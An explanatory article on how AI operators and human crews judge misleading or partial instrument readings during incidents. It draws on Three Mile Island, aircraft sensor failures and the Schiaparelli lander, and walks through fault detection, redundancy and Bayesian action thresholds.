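# Whether AI Operators Should Act on Automated or Partial Readings During Incidents

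## What an operator has to go on during an incident

An AI operator is an AI system with authority to change the state of equipment, such as by opening a valve, braking a car or cutting a server off from a network. It gets information about the equipment only through instruments, alarms and reports, and during an incident some of these may be wrong, late, missing or in conflict. The operator then has to decide whether to act on them anyway, check them first, or wait. Human crews have faced the same decision in control rooms and cockpits for decades. One of the most closely studied cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979.

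### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized-water reactor. Water kept liquid by high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where a separate supply of water boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank on the reactor's piping, called the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above a pool of water. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

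At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The automatic equipment had worked correctly so far, but thirteen seconds in, when the pressure was back down and the relief valve should have closed, it stuck open.

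The control panel had a light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The crew believed it had closed, and for more than two hours they did not know that the reactor was losing coolant through it.

A second instrument misled the staff about how much water remained. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so the plant had no gauge to show whether water covered the core. They inferred this from the water level in the pressurizer, which normally worked. But with the valve open, the pressure fell until water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the vessel and up into the pressurizer, so the gauge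 rose even as the core was losing water.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. Training had taught the crew to fear a system completely full of water, because its pressure is hard to control. About two and a half minutes later an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that if the crew had not cut this flow, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Instead, by 6:48 a.m. as much as two thirds of the core was above the water. The metal tubes around the fuel failed in about 90 percent of the rods. Little radioactivity escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on anyone's health.

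Plenty of evidence contradicted the crew's picture while this went on.

| When | What the crew could observe | What they made of it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot: about 230°F as the shift supervisor remembered it, up to 285°F in the recorded data | A valve that always leaked a little, plus leftover heat | Steam was pouring through the open valve |
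| First minutes onward | Pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose | Too much water in the system | Water was turning to steam in the reactor |
| From 4:11 a.m. | Water collected in the basement of the reactor building, eventually more than six feet of it | Water of unknown origin | The escaping coolant had overflowed its drain tank |
| 4:20 a.m. | Neutron counts in the core were higher than normal | Nothing; they missed its meaning | Steam bubbles were displacing water around the fuel |
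| Shortly after 5 a.m. | The main coolant pumps shook violently | A danger to the pumps, which they turned off | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The crew should not be judged too harshly. The drain pipe had been running at around 200°F for some time before the accident, so a hot pipe was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the crew had no way to separate the important ones from the rest. Nobody in the room had seen the central pattern, a rising level with falling pressure, either at the plant or in simulator training.

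Operators at the Davis-Besse plant, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had faced the same problem in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open. The water level rose while the pressure fell, and they too interfered with the emergency injection. The consequences were minor because the reactor was running at 9 percent power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but the President's Commission found that neither told other plants what operators ought to do. At Three Mile Island, the crew closed the same kind of backup valve at 6:22 a.m., after 2 hours and 22 minutes. It is still unclear who thought of closing it. The manufacturer's representative recalled asking about the valve on a conference call, while Frederick credited a supervisor from the incoming shift in one account and a lack of other ideas in another.

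### Readings and what they leave out

A reading is any report of the state of the equipment that reaches the operator through an instrument or a program. The two readings that misled the crew at Three Mile Island came from working instruments. The light correctly showed the signal sent to the valve, and the gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer, but the crew needed to know whether the valve was closed and whether water covered the core. A reading can therefore mislead an operator even when every component behind it works, and testing the instrument alone would not reveal the problem.

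Readings are partial when they leave out something the decision depends on, because an instrument is missing, failed, delayed or out of range. The crew had all of these problems at once. No gauge measured the water in the vessel, several instruments ran off their scales, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed.

Contrary evidence consists of other readings, physical reasoning or human reports that would be unlikely if the reading in question were true. For example, six feet of water in the basement would be hard to explain if the relief valve were shut, so it is evidence against a reading that shows the valve as shut. A pipe at 200°F is much weaker evidence if the pipe is always about that hot.

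A safe state is a condition, such as shutdown, that equipment can be put into to remove or greatly reduce a hazard. For a car, it may be a stop at the roadside. A reactor is harder to make safe because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction ends, at first with about 6 percent of the earlier heat. Shutdown is therefore safe only while water cools the core. The crew's reactor shut down within seconds, but their actions over the next two hours deprived the core of cooling.

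Automated readings come in four kinds, which differ in how much the information has been processed before it reaches the operator. A raw value comes more or less straight from one sensor, like the temperature of the drain pipe. It can be wrong because the sensor is faulty or in the wrong place.

A calculated value combines a measurement with other measurements or with an assumption. At 7:20 a.m. a radiation monitor high in the reactor building showed 8 rems (a unit of radiation dose) per hour. The monitor sat behind lead meant to cut the radiation reaching it by a factor of 100, so the staff estimated the true level at about 800 rems per hour. That estimate depended on the factor of 100 being right. When a computer does this kind of calculation and displays only the result, the operator may never learn that it relies on an assumption.

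An alarm shows whether a value has crossed a limit, but by itself it doesn't show how far past the limit the value has gone. Someone chose that limit in advance, usually with normal operation in mind.

The last kind is a diagnosis or recommendation, in which a program names a cause or proposes an action. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes one such program at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Engineers there claimed that it had diagnosed a faulty sensor in a test loop for reactor components and explained the fault to the operators. Enlit adds that this shows the system can be trusted in complex settings, but one reported diagnosis is weak evidence for that. A diagnosis is still a reading in the sense above. It can be wrong because of errors in its inputs or because the program reasoned badly, and it is the easiest kind of reading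 to act on without looking further.

### Two ways to be wrong

An operator can act on a false reading or fail to act on a true one. The drain pipe at Three Mile Island shows why it is hard to reduce both errors. One emergency procedure required the crew to close the backup valve once the pipe reached 130°F. Another treated 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. Before the accident, the shift supervisor, William Zewe, had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just over 200°F. A crew that followed the 130°F rule would have been responding to a false sign of an open valve almost constantly, and the 200°F rule would occasionally have produced a false alarm. In practice, the crew had come to use some higher limit of their own, and on the night of the accident they explained away a reading of 230°F.

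Any single temperature limit on that pipe has this problem. The pipe temperatures produced by a slightly leaky valve and an open one overlap, at least in the first minutes, so a lower limit catches more open valves but raises more false alarms, and a higher limit does the reverse. An operator can avoid this trade-off only by using better evidence, such as a sensor that detects the valve's position, or sump and pressure readings that, combined with the pipe temperature, help distinguish a leaky valve from an open one.

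When there are several readings, the two errors can also reinforce each other. The crew misunderstood the state of the plant, and that led them both to cut the emergency water in response to a misleading level reading and to fail to act on a true pipe temperature and a true water alarm. Advice to "be more cautious" would not have helped them much, because cutting the flow was the cautious move as they understood the plant. Part of the response after the accident was to rewrite emergency procedures so that crews could protect the core without first working out what had failed.

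### What counts as an AI operator

Most kinds of automation that already connect instruments to equipment are not AI operators. An ordinary control loop, such as a thermostat, compares a measurement with a set value and adjusts a device by a fixed rule, without checking whether the measurement is right. A protective system is separate from normal control and forces a safe state when a fixed limit is crossed. The standard example is the circuit that dropped the control rods at Three Mile Island, which does not require anyone to understand the incident.

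A decision aid gives information or advice to a person, who then decides. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chat program that would do this in nuclear plants. Instead of collecting sensor data by hand, an operator would type a question about the state of the plant and get an answer in words. The paper warns that the program can give wrong information and that a user who does not notice may draw the wrong conclusion. A person would still have to act on the answer before it affected the plant.

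An AI operator takes in many readings, estimates what is going on, and changes the equipment, with no person approving at least some of its actions. The same software can be a decision aid at one plant and an operator at another, depending on the authority people have given it. In practice the difference can be small, because people tend to follow automated advice even against other evidence (automation bias), and a person who approves everything prevents few mistakes.

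Many of the systems now proposed for such work are language-model agents. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can only produce text, so to make an agent, developers connect it to a second program that can run tools, such as a search engine, a database query or a command to a pump. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the second program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. The model then writes its next step, and the process repeats until the task is done.

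An AI agent that works through tools relies on their output as a human crew relies on gauges and lights. If the agent requests the pressure at a pump, the tool might return "14.2 bar". That number may have passed through a sensor, a transmitter, a database and a query, and any of them can fail and still leave an ordinary-looking number, such as an hour-old value or a default that the database fills in when the sensor stops reporting. The agent can notice such a failure only through its tools. The Three Mile Island crew knew that their pumps were shaking, but an agent would know this only if someone had connected a vibration sensor to a tool and the agent thought to call it.

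An agent can face a problem similar to the one with the old valve light. When it orders a valve to close, it may get back a message that the command succeeded, meaning that the control system accepted the command. To learn where the valve is, the agent has to check a separate instrument that measures the valve's position.

### How far AI systems hold such authority in late 2026

In US nuclear plants, AI so far gives operators hardly anything to go on during an incident, although headlines can suggest otherwise. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have this year had the chance to integrate AI into their operations, and that most have accepted. "Operations" is a broad word here, because the main product in the report is a decision aid more for paperwork than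 for incidents. This is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, from the California company Atomic Canyon, which became available across the fleet in August. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way to help plant staff find their way through masses of documents. One of its two assistants answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

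A Chinese summary of the same Spectrum report, IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* ("US nuclear reactors begin to adopt AI"), gives a similar account of a competitor, Nuclearn, whose software searches plant records to speed up filings or find how staff solved a past problem. It also reports the view of Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, that regulation and risk will keep AI from making decisions about running plants in the short or long term. Lauderdale sells to a very cautious industry and has a commercial reason to reassure it. His description of the present matches what the products do, but his forecast has no such support.

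Others want to go further. The trade magazine POWER reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are working on PROMETHEUS, a planned first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in Vienna, Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy described a future in which nuclear energy and AI advance each other. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that speakers there envisioned AI designing, building and even running the plants. These ambitions and the demonstration project are still a long way from an AI system controlling a commercial reactor.

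AI systems already act on automated readings in other fields. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, and their software uses data from cameras, radar and laser sensors to steer and brake. A car can often reach a safe state within seconds by slowing down and pulling over, though a needless stop in fast traffic is itself dangerous. In computer networks, security software disconnects machines that appear to be infected without waiting for a person, and companies have begun to let language-model agents investigate outages and restart or roll back the services they judge to be at fault. A wrong restart is usually easy to undo, which partly explains why agents got this authority over servers well before anyone offered it to them over reactors.

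## How a wrong reading is detected, and when detection fails

The valve light and the level gauge at Three Mile Island both worked, but they misled the crew because of what they measured. Many other wrong readings come from an instrument that has broken, gone out of adjustment or reached the end of its range. An operator can sometimes see this in the reading itself, but usually has to compare the reading with another instrument of the same kind or with a value calculated from other measurements in the plant.

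### Ways an instrument goes wrong

Attarha and Förster, in *Sensing the Unknowns*, a study of air-quality sensors from the University of Bremen, describe a reading with one equation:

reading = β + α × true value + noise

In a working instrument, β is 0, α is 1 and the noise is small. A constant β other than 0 is a bias, and a β that grows with time is a drift. An α other than 1 is a gain error. When an instrument is stuck, the true value drops out of the equation and the reading stays constant. The equation doesn't cover some faults, such as a lost signal or an instrument that measures the wrong thing. The table below shows how each fault might look on the level gauge of a water tank 3 meters deep.

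| Fault | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The gauge reads 0.10 m too high at every level | A believable level that rises and falls with the water |
| Gain error | The gauge reads 5% too high | A believable level, with the largest error when the tank is nearly full |
| Drift | The error grows by 0.01 m every hour | What looks like a slow, real change |
| Stuck value | The gauge shows 1.42 m whatever the level | A steady tank |
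| Saturation | The scale ends at 2.5 m and the water is at 2.9 m | A steady reading at the end of the scale |
| Lost signal | A cable breaks | A blank, an error code, a zero, or the last good value repeated |
| Noise and spikes | The reading jumps to 2.8 m and back | Obvious jitter, and sometimes false alarms |
| Measuring a proxy | The gauge measures pressure at the bottom and assumes the tank holds plain water | A correct pressure, converted into a wrong level if the liquid gets lighter or heavier |

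Blanks and spikes are easy to notice. Bias and drift are much harder, because the reading still follows real changes in the plant and looks normal. A stuck value is also hard to notice, because operators hope to see a steady reading. A working instrument usually flickers in its last digit, so a value that repeats exactly for several minutes is suspect. But if software rounds the output, the flicker disappears and a stuck gauge looks the same as a healthy one.

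An AI operator that gets only "1.42 m" from a tool can't see the signs that the reading may be wrong. It also needs the recent readings, the time of the last measurement and any warning flags, such as the one an instrument may set when it reaches its measurement limit.

One cause can also produce several faults at once, so real faults don't always fit a single row in a table of fault types. A common type of carbon dioxide sensor shines infrared light through the air and measures how much the gas absorbs. According to Attarha and Förster, as the lamp ages, the sensor can develop a bias, a gain error or a drift, or get stuck.

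### Voting among redundant instruments

The simplest defense against a wrong reading is to install more than one instrument. With two, a large difference shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. With three, software can follow the majority, for example by using the middle value and ignoring an instrument that stays too far from the other two.

Suppose each of three instruments is wrong with probability p = 0.01, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three fail. The probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.0003, which is less than a thirtieth of the probability that a single instrument is wrong. This slightly overstates the risk, because two broken instruments produce a wrong majority only if their errors are similar. If one reads far too high and the other far too low, the middle value is still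 right.

The formula above assumes that the instruments fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several instruments fail together, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The cause may be ice, a shared power supply, or a technician who made the same mistake on all three. If 5 percent of each instrument's failures come from causes that affect all three, the probability of a common failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The remaining, independent failures have probability 0.0095 per instrument, for which the formula gives about 0.0003. The total is about 0.0008.

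Common causes therefore produce roughly two thirds of the wrong majorities, even though they are behind only one failure in twenty. Adding more instruments of the same kind barely helps. With five, the probability of a false majority from independent failures would be only about 0.00001, but the 0.0005 from common causes would remain. Using instruments that differ in measuring principle, location or power supply helps more. The 5 percent is an assumption, and the figure for a real plant is hard to estimate because common-cause failures are rare.

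Two sensors failed together on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich on November 5, 2014, with 109 people on board. The plane had three vanes, small fins that turn with the airflow, to measure the angle at which it met the oncoming air (the angle of attack). If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so the flight computers lower the nose when the angle reaches a limit.

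According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, all three vanes worked at takeoff. About eight minutes later, at around 19,500 feet and −35°C, the first and second vanes froze within about a minute of each other. Their readings stayed at 4.2° and 4.6°, which are believable angles.

For several minutes this did no harm. But the limit falls as a plane flies faster relative to the speed of sound, and during the climb it fell to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot at 8:03:52, the computers were using an angle 0.3° above the limit, so they pushed the nose down. He pulled his control stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the plane was soon losing about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and leveled off at about 27,000 feet, after the plane had lost about 4,000 feet. He then had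 to keep the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour.

The third vane had not frozen, but as long as the first two were available, the computers calculated the angle from those two alone and used the third only for monitoring, so the nose-down command needed no vote. The two frozen vanes did outvote the correct one, as people sometimes describe this incident, but only after the plane was already going down. About a minute after the nose-down command, the computers rejected the third vane's data because it differed too much from the data from the other two.

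The rejection rule compared each vane's reading with the average of all three. If two readings agree and the third differs, the average is twice as far from the third as from the other two. The third reading therefore crosses the rejection threshold first, whether it is right or wrong.

The rejection also misled the people looking for the cause. A fault message on board pointed to the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested looking up the angle values and, if necessary, switching off the unit that processed that sensor's data. The crew switched it off, nothing changed, and they switched it back on. At 8:52, after reviewing the values, the technicians wrote that the first and second vanes might be frozen. Seven minutes later the crew switched off the second unit. The flight controls went into a mode without this protection, the captain no longer had to pull back, and the plane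 landed safely.

Two vanes had also frozen on an Airbus A320 that crashed near Perpignan, France, in November 2008. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that water had entered those sensors when the plane was rinsed three days earlier. On the Lufthansa plane, the manufacturer found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. That plane's three vanes had the same part number, so whatever made one vulnerable probably applied to the others. In December 2014 Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened, and the US Department of Transportation later published a rule requiring airlines to replace certain vanes.

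### Checking a reading against the rest of the plant

A residual is the difference between an instrument's reading and the value predicted from other measurements and physics. Because the prediction can come from different kinds of instruments, a residual check can catch a common-cause failure that voting misses.

Residuals are never exactly zero, since every measurement has some error. The usual test statistic is the residual divided by the size of the error one would expect when everything works:

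z = (measured value − predicted value) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual, which combines the uncertainties of the instrument and the prediction. A common threshold is 3, because if the errors are normally distributed, z falls outside the range from −3 to 3 by chance only about 0.27 percent of the time. A program that checks once a second would still raise over 200 false alarms a day if the errors were independent. Designers can raise the threshold or wait for several large residuals in a row, but either change delays or prevents the detection of some real faults.

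A tank has a floor area of 10 m². Flow meters show 30 m³ of water entering each hour and 20 m³ leaving. The tank gains 10 m³ an hour, so its level must rise by 1 meter an hour. If the level gauge stays still for half an hour, its reading is 0.5 m below the expected level, so the residual is −0.5 m.

We can calculate σ by assuming that each flow meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 percent, or 0.6 m³/h for the inflow and 0.4 m³/h for the outflow. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.72 m³/h, or an uncertainty of 0.07 m/h in how fast the level changes. Over half an hour, this makes the level uncertain by less than 4 cm.

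The gauge adds its own uncertainty. Suppose the water is choppy and readings from a working gauge would scatter by 10 cm. The change between two readings would then have a standard deviation of about 14 cm. Combining this with the uncertainty from the flow meters gives σ ≈ 0.15 m and z ≈ −3.4, so the check catches the stuck gauge within half an hour. With a scatter of 1 cm, it would take less than three minutes.

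Waiting may not reveal a slow drift. Suppose the gauge works but drifts upward by 0.01 m/h. After t hours, the drift has added 0.01t meters to the residual, but the flow meters alone have added about 0.07t meters of uncertainty. The ratio stays at about 0.14 however long the operator waits. To catch this drift at a threshold of 3, the flow meters would need errors of about 0.1 percent, about a twentieth of their present size.

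Shutting both valves for a while may be easier. With nothing flowing in or out, the level should stay still, and flow meters whose errors are a percentage of the flow add no uncertainty. A gauge with a scatter of 1 cm would then reveal the drift in a little over four hours, if the valves close fully and the tank doesn't leak.

To catch small but persistent errors, designers can also keep a running sum. At each check, the program adds z minus a small allowance, such as 0.5, and resets the sum to zero if it goes negative. If z averages 1, the sum grows by about 0.5 per check and passes a limit of 5 after roughly ten checks, even though no single z came near 3. But a running sum also adds up any constant error in the prediction. In the tank, designers could not use the sum to tell a gauge that drifts by 0.01 m/h from an inflow meter that reads 0.1 m³/h too low.

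A residual check might also have helped on flight 1829. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle to the horizon minus the angle of the plane's path. When the captain took over, the nose was 3.5° below the horizon. The plane was losing 4,000 feet a minute at a speed of around 43,000 feet a minute, so its path sloped downward by about 5°. The angle of attack was therefore close to 2°, while the frozen vanes still gave about 4.5°. Shortly before the dive, the same rough calculation gives a gap of only about 1°, which could have come from gusts or measurement error, so the check would have worked best when the plane was already descending.

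Some detectors learn to recognize faults from examples instead of using a physical prediction. Real faults are rare, so developers often train these detectors on fault-free data with simulated faults added. Attarha and Förster tested whether this works by training a standard classifier on different kinds of simulated fault, then trying it on sensors that they had heated or dirtied, or that had aged.

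On an aged humidity sensor, a classifier trained on simulated drift was right 61.3 percent of the time, but its other scores show that it gave every reading the same label. Training on a simulated mixture of bias, gain error and noise raised accuracy to 84.4 percent, close to the 85.3 percent from training on real faulty data. The mixture helped much less for carbon dioxide, where it reached 88.6 percent and gain error alone reached 87.6 percent. For temperature, even training on real faults gave only 63.1 percent, barely better than using one label throughout. The simulated-fault results are the best obtained after adjusting the size of the faults, so a developer with no real faults to adjust against should expect worse.

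### Automatic control acting on a wrong reading

Detecting a wrong reading is useful only before the reading reaches the controls. In the two accidents below, the equipment already had the instruments needed for a cross-check.

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on October 29, 2018. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that all 189 people on board died. Much of the official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, concerns flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

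Boeing had added MCAS to improve the plane's handling at high angles of attack. If the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the angle of attack passed a limit, MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface to lower the nose. The plane had an angle-of-attack vane on each side and two flight control computers, but MCAS ran in only one computer per flight and used only the vane on that computer's side.

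The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left sensor. The replacement was misaligned by about 21°, and on the next flight it read that much higher than the right sensor. An installation test should have revealed the misalignment. The engineer said the test result was satisfactory, but the photographs he gave the investigators as evidence came from another aircraft.

Subtracting one vane's reading from the other would have exposed the problem. Even if each vane had an uncertainty of 1°, a difference of 21° would give a z of about 15. The comparison could not have shown which vane was wrong, but that wasn't necessary. MCAS was meant to improve handling in unusual maneuvers, so when the vanes disagreed, it could have warned the pilots without moving the tail.

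Boeing did not build in such a check. According to KNKT, this was partly because the company classed an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second lowest of four severity levels. Only the top two levels required engineers to analyze in detail the effects of each component failing and the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. KNKT concluded that such an analysis could have identified the danger of relying on one sensor. Boeing's simulator tests also did not include a false angle reading, and they moved the tail by at most 0.6°, although MCAS could move it by 2.5° at low speed.

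A false angle reading is worse than a single unwanted movement because it can trigger MCAS repeatedly. The pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. Boeing had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct each movement. Following official guidance, it also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. In the accident, the captain pulled back on the controls in under two seconds the first time, but MCAS moved the tail for ten seconds before he used the switches. On the second activation, he used them after eight seconds.

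The European Space Agency (ESA) lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on October 19, 2016, even though a cross-check had detected a problem. ESA's official inquiry, *ExoMars 2016* (2017), describes how a momentary failure to measure rotation led to the crash.

After the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, so the sensor set a saturation flag. While the flag was on, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning at the sensor's maximum rate and added up this rotation to estimate the lander's orientation. The flag stayed on for about a second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). By then the estimate was wrong by about 165°. The software calculated that the lander was almost upside down, but the lander was soon hanging nearly upright under its parachute.

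The radar altimeter then switched on and correctly measured the distance to the ground along its beams. The software converted this distance into a height by multiplying it by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. That estimate was above 90°, where the cosine is negative, so the calculated height was negative. With a tilt of 165°, for example, a distance of 4 km becomes a height of about −3.9 km.

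The software compared the radar data with its own motion estimates, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any mismatch would come from the radar. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without radar, so after the time limit the software used the radar data anyway. Neither the mismatch nor the time limit led the software to recheck the lander's orientation.

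Because the calculated height was below the ground, the software released the parachute and soon shut off the landing thrusters. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and it fell for another 34 seconds before hitting the surface at around 540 km/h.

A simple check for negative height would have shown that something was wrong, as would the radar echoes from the ground, which an upside-down lander could not have received. ESA found that the designers could have had the lander check accelerations, rotation rates, radar data and time against one another, and use them to provide a backup way of landing. The rotation sensor had worked properly. The engineers had expected its saturation flag to last 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured the duration when the sensor was delivered. With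 a flag that short, the orientation error would have been only a few degrees, and the inquiry judged that the landing would probably have succeeded.

### Finding the fault after a disagreement

A residual shows that at least one measurement or assumption is wrong, but not always which one. Schiaparelli's designers decided in advance which instrument to treat as faulty if there was a mismatch, and they chose the wrong one.

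In the tank example, the operator sees 30 m³/h flowing in, 20 m³/h flowing out, and a level that doesn't change. The level gauge may be stuck, the inflow meter may read 30 when only 20 is entering, or the outflow meter may read 20 when 30 is leaving. It is also possible that every instrument is right and the tank is leaking 10 m³/h. All four explanations produce the same three readings, so the operator can't tell them apart from those readings alone. A second level gauge would help. If it rises by 1 meter an hour, the first one is stuck. If it also stays still, a flow meter fault or a leak becomes more likely, though both gauges could have failed from a common cause.

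Engineers distinguish detecting a fault from isolating it, which means finding the part responsible. Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025) set up a test of both on a Volvo car engine in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*. They altered the readings of one of three sensors by 5 to 20 percent, or opened a small leak in the intake manifold, the passage that carries air to the cylinders. Six teams then built programs to identify the fault.

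One of the programs, by Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology, calculates 13 residuals, each comparing one signal with a prediction from one or more others. Ten of them use the manifold pressure sensor. If that sensor is wrong, those ten may grow while the other three stay small. Five of the 13 use the airflow meter, including two of the three that don't use the manifold pressure sensor. Different faults therefore tend to leave different patterns, and a program can learn to recognize them.

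With fewer residuals, there may be no pattern to use. One of the 13 residuals predicts the manifold pressure from the airflow alone. A faulty pressure sensor or airflow meter can disturb it. A leak can too, because the prediction assumes there is no leak.

Patterns can also become blurred when the controls react to a wrong reading. If a faulty sensor leads the engine's computer to change the throttle or the fuel, the engine itself behaves differently. Jung and colleagues point out that faults can spread beyond the sensor through such feedback. Training data are also limited. In the data given to the teams, the faulty manifold pressure sensor always read too low and the faulty airflow meter always read too high, while the test included errors in both directions.

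The remaining uncertainty matters because the explanations require different actions. If the gauge on the tank is stuck, the operator should stop or slow the inflow before the tank overflows. If the tank is leaking, the operator may need to keep water flowing in, especially if something downstream depends on it for cooling. If a flow meter is wrong, the tank may need no action.

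## Weighing the evidence and choosing to act, check or wait

An operator who can't tell which explanation is right still has to decide what to do. The best choice depends on how likely the dangerous explanation is and how bad each possible mistake would be. An invented example shows how to combine the two in a short calculation.

An AI operator runs a plant that handles flammable gas. Serious leaks occur in 1 of every 1,000 shifts. A gas alarm sounds in 99 percent of the shifts that have a leak and in 1 percent of those that don't. The pipes have a pressure gauge, which works on a different principle from the alarm and has its own power supply. The alarm has just sounded. The operator can shut the plant down, check the gauge first, or wait.

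### From an alarm to a probability

When the alarm sounds, the probability of a leak is only about 9 percent, even though the alarm detects 99 percent of leaks. Out of 100,000 shifts, about 100 have a leak, and the alarm sounds in 99 of these. It also sounds in 1 percent of the 99,900 shifts without a leak, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are therefore real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. Write P(leak | alarm) for the probability of a leak given that the alarm has sounded. Then

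P(leak | alarm) = P(alarm | leak) × P(leak) / P(alarm)

P(no leak | alarm) = P(alarm | no leak) × P(no leak) / P(alarm)

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one cancels P(alarm) and leaves what Arbital's *Bayes' rule* calls the odds form:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm | leak) / P(alarm | no leak)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the dangerous event is real than if it is not. For the alarm it is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The odds of a leak start at 1 to 999 and rise to 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10, which is again a probability of 9 percent.

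The operator then checks the gauge, and the pressure is normal. The gauge reads normal in 10 percent of real leaks, because small leaks barely lower the pressure, and in 95 percent of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105. Multiplying the previous odds by this ratio lowers them to about 1 to 96, a probability of 1 percent. A low reading would have had a ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 and raised the probability to 64 percent.

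Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the alarm and the gauge err independently, meaning that once we know whether there is a leak, the alarm gives no further information about what the gauge will show.

The alarm is strong evidence of a leak, but the probability stays low because leaks are so rare. People judging by intuition often overlook this rarity, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson calculated how the rarity of attacks affects programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. His example was a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. Even if the program caught every attack, one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events would mean that only about 2 percent of its alarms were real. For two thirds of them to be real, it could raise only one false alarm per 100,000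 harmless events.

Axelsson also found that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of attacks the program catches. The same is true at the gas plant, where catching every leak would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9.0 to 9.1 percent, while cutting false alarms to a tenth of their present rate would raise it to 50 percent.

### The probability at which to act

Whether a 1 percent chance of a leak justifies a shutdown depends on the losses from each possible mistake. Let p be the probability of a leak, C the loss from a needless shutdown, and M the extra loss from missing a leak. A real leak would require a shutdown anyway, so M excludes the loss from that shutdown.

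If the operator shuts down, it loses C when there is no leak, so the average cost is (1 − p) × C. If it carries on, it loses M when there is one, so the average cost is p × M. The two are equal when

p = C / (C + M)

The action threshold is the probability of a leak above which shutting down does less harm on average than continuing to run. If missing a leak is as bad as 200 needless shutdowns, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. If it is as bad as 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent.

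| What the operator knows | Probability of a leak | If a miss costs 200 shutdowns | If a miss costs 50 shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | below 0.1% | Carry on | Carry on |
| Alarm, gauge not yet read | 9% | Shut down | Shut down |
| Alarm, normal pressure | 1% | Shut down | Carry on |
| Alarm, low pressure | 64% | Shut down | Shut down |

When the gauge reads normal, two operators can agree on every fact about the plant and still be right to do opposite things if their miss costs differ. At a miss cost of 200, the operator shuts down even though it is 99 percent sure that there is no leak. It has weighed the evidence against a leak and found it too weak to justify keeping the plant running.

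The formula can also narrow a disagreement about how bad a missed leak would be. Once the gauge reads normal, the odds of a leak are 1 to 96, so the operator should shut down if missing a leak would be more than 96 times as bad as a needless shutdown. The plant's owners may never agree on exactly how bad a gas explosion would be, especially if it could kill people, but for this decision they only need to agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

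### What a check is worth

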